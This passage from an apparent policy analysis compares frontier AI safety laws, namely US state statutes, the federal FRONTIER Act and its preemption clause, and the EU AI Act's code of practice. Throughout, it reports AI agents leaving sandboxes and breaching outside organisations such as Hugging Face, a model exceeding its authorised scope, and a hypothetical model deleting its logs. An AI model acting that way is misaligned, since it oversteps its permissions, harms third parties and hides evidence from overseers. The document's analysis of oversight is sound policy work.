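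Illinois's law and California's SB 813 both ban payments that depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from switching auditors the following year, and neither requires the developer to explain the switch. California's power to suspend verifiers for conflicts of interest or poor work should discourage the worst behaviour, but it is less useful against an auditor who asks slightly easier questions than its competitors. Verifiers must report their methods to the agency and Legislature every year, so outsiders may be able to spot unusually easy tests.

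The state could prevent much of this by assigning auditors itself. Illinois already has a way to collect money from developers, and lawmakers could extend it to cover audit fees. Developers could no longer choose a friendly firm, but they might worry more about sharing secrets with an auditor they did not trust.

Companies could influence the standards as well as the auditors. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers will benefit if the tests are easy. Competing companies may expose one another's self-serving proposals, but they share an interest in keeping tests cheap.

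Several developers have supported state regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend it to cover monitoring during training and evaluation. One possible reason for this support is that the laws require little that the companies were not already doing. SB 53's findings give some support for this explanation, since they describe the major developers as having already voluntarily adopted published frameworks.

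A company can have a good reason to support a law that requires what it already does. Without the law, a rival can save money by publishing nothing, and a future chief executive can drop the practice without telling anyone. A developer's support for SB 53 is therefore only weak evidence that the law is ineffective. Its position on state-assigned auditors, or on giving officials the unredacted audit report, would reveal more about how much outside control it would accept.

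## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state authority

Congress could replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how much state law a statute preempts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would impose national duties on frontier developers and stop states from adding their own on the same subjects. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed allowing stricter state laws.

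### Three kinds of preemption

Suppose Congress requires every large developer to have an outside audit once a year, and one state requires an audit every six months.

Under ordinary preemption, the state's rule is invalid only if it conflicts with the federal one. A developer can obey both by having two audits a year, so the state's rule would probably be upheld. The developer could still argue that Congress chose one audit a year as a deliberate compromise, which the state's rule would undermine.

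Under broad preemption, Congress reserves a whole subject, such as audits of AI developers, for federal law. A state then cannot enforce its own audit rule, even if every developer could easily obey both that rule and the federal one.

Floor preemption makes the federal rule a minimum. If the federal rule requires an annual audit, a state can still require one every six months, but a state rule requiring one only every two years would be preempted. State rules that are stricter in one respect and looser in another are harder to judge. For example, someone would have to decide whether a six-monthly audit that covers only cybersecurity protects the public better than a full annual one.

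### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A version of the moratorium went into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws himself. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole broadband programme at $42.5 billion, so the threat was serious for rural states.

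An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force has to persuade a judge like any other plaintiff. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a court rules on it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons to change its law, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

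The White House also approached legislators directly. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed HB 286, which covered models above 10^26 operations. It put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. The bill also required incident reports within 15 days and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce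 the bill.

On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, notes that states could still enforce general laws, protect children and consumers, control zoning and set rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating any new federal body with broad power to make AI rules. Under this framework, Congress would therefore remove state rules on frontier development without creating a regulator to write federal ones.

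Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states more in return. Their discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the freeze would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council,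 supported the draft.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took another route to preemption on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. In the statement, the agency argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This is a claim about ordinary preemption, which requires a federal rule for the state law to conflict with, and no such rule exists yet for audits and incident reports at frontier developers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A court might give the agency's view some weight but would decide the question itself.

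### What H.R. 9925 would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. The bill kept the June draft's main idea but dropped much of the rest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

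| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new or substantially modified model; critical safety incidents reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; annual outside audit of compliance; registration; quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
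| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Licensed verifier that assesses whether the safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months |

The bill is tougher than California's SB 53 in several ways. Even the smallest frontier developer can be fined for hiding an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The government can also ask a court to order a developer to comply.

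The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face attack, which was not reportable in California, would very likely have qualified. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due around 23 July, by which time it had already told the public. The reporting duty would matter more for the 80 or so losses of control during OpenAI's testing, because outsiders know little about most of them. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer might well argue that an agent briefly leaving its sandbox doesn't qualify.

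As in Illinois, the annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a very large developer could not pass merely by following a weak one. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that is optimistic about the benefits, such as curing diseases, could justify a great deal of risk.

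The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and officials can demand the unredacted version. If the report recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the correction.

#### The power to order a stop

Section 8 goes further than any of the state laws. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

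The secretary could use this power in the hypothetical training run in which a model deleted its logs, but would first have to learn about it. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so arguably the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close. A developer would dispute that reading and could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

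Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If a secretary were reluctant to act, nobody else in the executive branch could use another law to restrict the model.

#### The office that would enforce it

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position only through a definition. The bill never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, but H.R. 9925 has neither. Its registration fees can cover only the cost of registration. Congress could add money later, but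 an office without experts would struggle to judge whether a verifier's methods are sound.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under H.R. 9925, however much it spent. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies instead of relying on the properties of individual models. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

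They think training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator must decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that the company had to repeat. H.R. 9925 settles some of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it lets officials only raise the threshold, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

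A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous capability, but companies would then have a reason not to look for one. Regulating how models are used also has problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a Texas bill from 2025 might have required an impact assessment from a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. And a company that uses a model can hardly be expected to find a tendency to deceive that the model learned in training.

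Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking, where the law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators can focus on each product because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A company-based law could cover the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee, neither of which is a property of a model. It could also require disclosures at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. H.R. 9925 leaves that decision to the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification".

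The main objection to a spending threshold is that it would cover only the largest developers and miss everyone else, including a small developer whose model could help make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, but they argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks. That argument seems right, and the objection applies to compute thresholds too, since a dangerous model that is cheap to train might easily fall below 10^26 operations. A company could also try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements.

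H.R. 9925 combines the two approaches, using compute to decide whether a developer is covered and money to decide how strictly it is regulated. It also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which makes it harder to avoid the thresholds by using subsidiaries. However, the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have no duty to publish a framework, although its models might be as dangerous as any other developer's.

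### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the text filed in the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from adopting or enforcing anything that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The preemption is broad within those subjects and, unlike the June freeze, never expires. It also protects developers of any AI model, including developers too small to have duties under the bill.

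The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Act's use of "new" is less clear. It could mean duties that states create after the federal law passes, or any duties beyond the federal ones. The Act bans states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which favours the second reading, but a state could argue for the first.

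The bill could also leave companies free of the state duties for several months before the federal ones apply. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, but section 9 has no delayed start.

States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchases. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it should survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers might survive too, because it falls outside the three subjects. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticises the bill for giving employees no way to report violations of the federal rules.

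State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement might then end it.

### Trahan's November outline

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

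The change would matter a good deal to a state such as Utah. Section 9(b) would block the requirements for safety plans and incident reports in Fiefia's bill. With a floor, his 15-day reporting deadline would still give way to the federal 72 hours, but Utah could require a stricter safety plan than Congress does. A floor would not create a single rulebook, because any state could set stricter rules. Developers would also want to know who decides whether a state law is more protective. If Congress leaves that to the courts, judges may spend years comparing audit rules one by one.

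### What each side wants

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says preemption "for its own sake" is not the objective. He gives an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He told a panel on 1 December that such inconsistencies are hardest on smaller businesses, which may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

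This is a good argument about consumer apps but a weaker one about frontier safety, because only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, all of them can afford lawyers, and the three state laws are nearly identical. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

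The administration bases its case on national strategy. A model trained in California serves the whole country, so one state's legislature can slow an industry that every state depends on and that competes with China's. The White House framework says states should not govern areas "better suited to the Federal Government". This is persuasive for catastrophic risk, since a cyberattack can cross state borders, but it supports strong federal rules rather than the light ones the administration has asked for.

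EPIC agrees that Congress should lead. Its director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest protections that states have enacted, match them in federal law and let ordinary preemption resolve any direct conflicts. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it, and companies would get most of the consistency they want. The difficulty would be getting Congress to agree on such a law.

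State legislators say they can act while Congress argues, and that their experiments show federal lawmakers what works. In June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that the signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said on the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of H.R. 9925. His disagreement with its sponsors is therefore narrower than it sounds, though states will want to keep their own safety laws until Congress passes one.

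### The new Congress and the veto

In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so broad preemption on the White House's terms has little chance of passing. H.R. 9925 will lapse with the old Congress, and Trahan will have to introduce her version again. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own framework would probably replace her bipartisan bill as the basis for legislation.

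Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump would also have little reason to sign a bill setting a floor that protects the state laws he has told the Justice Department to challenge. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 shows that Republican senators will defend state authority, but voting to remove a moratorium is easier than overriding a president of their own party.

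However, he cannot veto an investigation. Democratic committees will be able to subpoena developers' incident records and question their executives, and incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies.

Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. Until Congress acts, the state laws stay in place, and states may pass more. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

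## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already has a law that binds frontier developers, while the US Congress is still debating one. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including companies based in California or China. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, enforces these rules through its AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a detailed way to comply and suggests which executives should be responsible for which parts of the work.

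### Which models the Act covers

The AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of outside experts.

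The presumption does not depend on revenue, so a start-up that earns too little to face California's fines would still have to meet the full European duties. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may learn of the model while it is still in training.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely. This is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

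### Duties and penalties

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

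Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack. The article does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

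The Commission can now demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help. The Commission also has the stronger power to restrict a model's availability in Europe, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported when the powers took effect.

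Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above California's limit for a single violation.

### What a company must write down

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

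A company that signs the code must write a framework for managing systemic risk. For each main risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards it will need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher one. For example, a developer might set one tier for models that can find simple software flaws and another for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided, and predict that it will have a model at the second tier within nine months.

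The framework also explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including the safety margin it allows in case its tests underestimated the model or people find ways around its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must strengthen its safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes further. This rule covers development and internal use as well as release. A signatory has therefore promised to stop training in some circumstances, which OpenAI's agreement with California does not clearly require.

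But the company chooses the criteria. In the hypothetical training run, the developer would have to decide whether a model that deleted its logs had reached one of the developer's tiers for loss of control. The code requires the developer to consider that risk but doesn't specify how much concealment is too much, so two signatories could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

The code makes it harder for a company to weaken its safety framework unnoticed. Each new version needs a log of what changed and why, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, the company must also check whether it followed its framework and record any failures. Anthropic's safety policy no longer includes a pledge to pause, but as a signatory of the code Anthropic still promises to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It could argue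 that a risk is acceptable because a rival would otherwise take the same one, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a second document, the Model Report. In it, the company justifies its decision to proceed and describes what would make that justification fail. The report also includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did. No American state routinely receives evidence this detailed. The company can redact the report only where national-security law requires it, and generally has to update it every six months for its most capable models.

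### Responsibility inside the company

Under the code, companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. A large company is presumed to have done this properly if it follows the arrangement below.

| Role | Who holds it | What the person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Supervises how the company manages risk |
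| Ownership | Executives such as the head of research or head of product | Manage the risks that their own work creates and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development | Helps with risk assessments and monitors how they are done |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit | Tells the board or independent body whether the system is adequate |

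In the hypothetical case, the head of research would be responsible for the problem and could not leave it to the safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no product to ship, would assess it, and the board committee would hear from an auditor as well as from managers. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources are probably as important as their titles, because a risk officer who cannot get computing time cannot test the model.

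The arrangement does not give the risk officer or the auditor a veto, and it does not require board members to know anything about AI.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

A signatory must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It must justify either exception in its Model Report.

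Both exceptions are partly reasonable, because testing every small update would waste scarce expertise. However, the company is the first to judge whether two models are similarly safe, and evaluators are likely to be scarcest for the newest and most dangerous capabilities. A company that relies on the second exception is supposed to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

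After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its strongest model on the market, the model's reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those Transluce obtained from OpenAI, but they would not let Transluce publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

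Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described external testing as an obligation under the Act in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The firmer commitment to external testing is in the code of practice, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

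### Reporting an incident

The code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

| What happened | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
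| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

If the Hugging Face attack had clearly fallen under these rules, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July, because OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That report would have named the victim and the models, described the chain of events and explained OpenAI's response. If OpenAI had filed it on the last day, an update would have been due by 22 August. If OpenAI had considered the incident resolved on 26 August, when it published its technical report, the final report would have been due by 25 October. The final report must include a root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses.

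OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident well before 25 July, so it could easily have met the first deadline. But the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI noticed that its agents were involved, which was after the attack ended. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report, although the code requires it to look for incidents, including in press and police reports. The report goes to officials rather than the victim, so another provision would have to ensure that a hacked organisation hears about the incident.

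### What signing changes

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and regulators must consider its commitments under the code when they set a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would assume that it complies. Article 53 grants that presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised European standard, a formal technical standard that would replace reliance on the code. CSET writes that signatories do benefit from the presumption, but the code itself acknowledges that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

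OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code, as GPAI Safeguards, a website about it, also records. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

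Kaplan had a point about the code's detail, since the Act doesn't mention chief risk officers or five random examples from each test. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and it will have to explain its alternative to the officials who helped produce the code. Signing may well be easier for a company that already has a safety framework and expects to sell in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

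Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

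On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests under the Act, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen also told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had received binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

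In the latest known step, on 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

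That admission suggests a general weakness in incident reporting. Even with deadlines and large fines, a regulator may receive separate reports and still not know how often models escape. A regular count of all losses of control, including harmless ones, would help more than another deadline.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. The Commission's November letters were also requests for information. This record is modest, but four months is not long for a new regulator to build a case that will survive in court. Virkkunen says requests for information always come first and formal investigations are possible.

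### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

A court might decide that the Act does not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model contains the same exclusion. OpenAI never intended to release one of the models involved.

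A Commission official gave a different interpretation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but believes they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face.

This interpretation fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to protect research that stays in the laboratory. The exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental attack on another company. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model were already on sale in Europe, because the provider would then have duties to manage its risks throughout its life.

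Whether the Act covers tests matters for more than two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If the Act doesn't cover a test until a model escapes, the AI Office can ask about a weak sandbox only after the sandbox has failed.

### Models that never leave the company

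The AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models with systemic risk do not qualify. If OpenAI used a powerful unreleased model in a European office, it would probably have to comply with the Act.

It is much less clear that the Act covers a model that stays in San Francisco and only writes code for OpenAI's researchers, because nobody has placed that model on the market or put it into service in Europe. The AI Office could still learn something about the internal model from a Model Report on a released one, which must describe how the company plans to develop the released model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. But a general description of plans would not reveal that an internal model had started deleting its logs.

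The Commission's strongest remedies also reach only the European market. It can keep a model off that market, and that threat may persuade a company to change how it trains its models. But it has no express power to order a halt to training in California, and a recall in Europe would leave the model running everywhere else.

### Forty people working on safety

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, before its powers took effect. This is a large team compared with the six METR evaluators at Anthropic, but it has to supervise every developer whose model crosses the threshold.

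The office can call on other experts. The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel in June, as announced in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and has since named a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler reports that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A company employee could save the office's staff months of reading by telling them which training run to ask about.

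### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since its first weeks in office. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That spring the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

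The complaint that the rules discriminate against American companies has some basis, because most frontier developers are American and will bear most of the cost. But the threshold is the same for everyone, Mistral has signed the code, and the Commission has sent requests to Chinese companies. A stronger objection is that Europe is regulating how American companies develop products in America. The EU can answer that it only sets conditions for selling in Europe, as it does for cars and medicines, though this answer is weaker when a model hasn't been released.

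The objections could affect enforcement even if they never change the law. The Commission negotiates with the US government over trade and defence, so a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would cause political problems that a fine on a small European company would not.

### Standards abroad and products withheld

Supporters of the Act expect it to influence companies and governments outside Europe. A developer trains and tests a model once for the whole world, so a risk assessment done for the EU also covers American users. Much of the code resembles the duties in the American state laws, so a single framework for all of them is practical. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that laws in South Korea and Vietnam and proposals in Canada and Brazil also regulate AI as a product with safety risks.

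Other countries' laws may resemble the Act without having been inspired by it, and developers had voluntary frameworks before the code existed. The blog also describes the Act as a space for continual experiment, which makes it less stable. Other countries may hesitate to copy rules that the EU is still revising.

Companies can also respond by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable, and Apple delayed AI features on its phones there. These cases show that companies are willing to withhold products over regulation, but their main concerns were privacy and competition law, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. When Google signed the code in 2025, it warned that the rules could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

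The code makes some allowance for this. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may release a model with a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Virkkunen seems willing to accept that some models will not be released in the EU. She told dpa that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous.

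Keeping a dangerous model off the European market protects Europeans from some misuse, but it also removes the clearest legal reason for the AI Office to inspect the model. The developer could still train the model in the United States and use it internally, and agents running on it could still reach European computers over the internet.

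## Proposals to slow frontier development jointly

The European Commission can threaten to take a model off the market, but only developers are known to have halted frontier training in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work that summer and autumn.

| Company | Trigger | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
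| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned October release | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently its own models' breaches of outside organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments |

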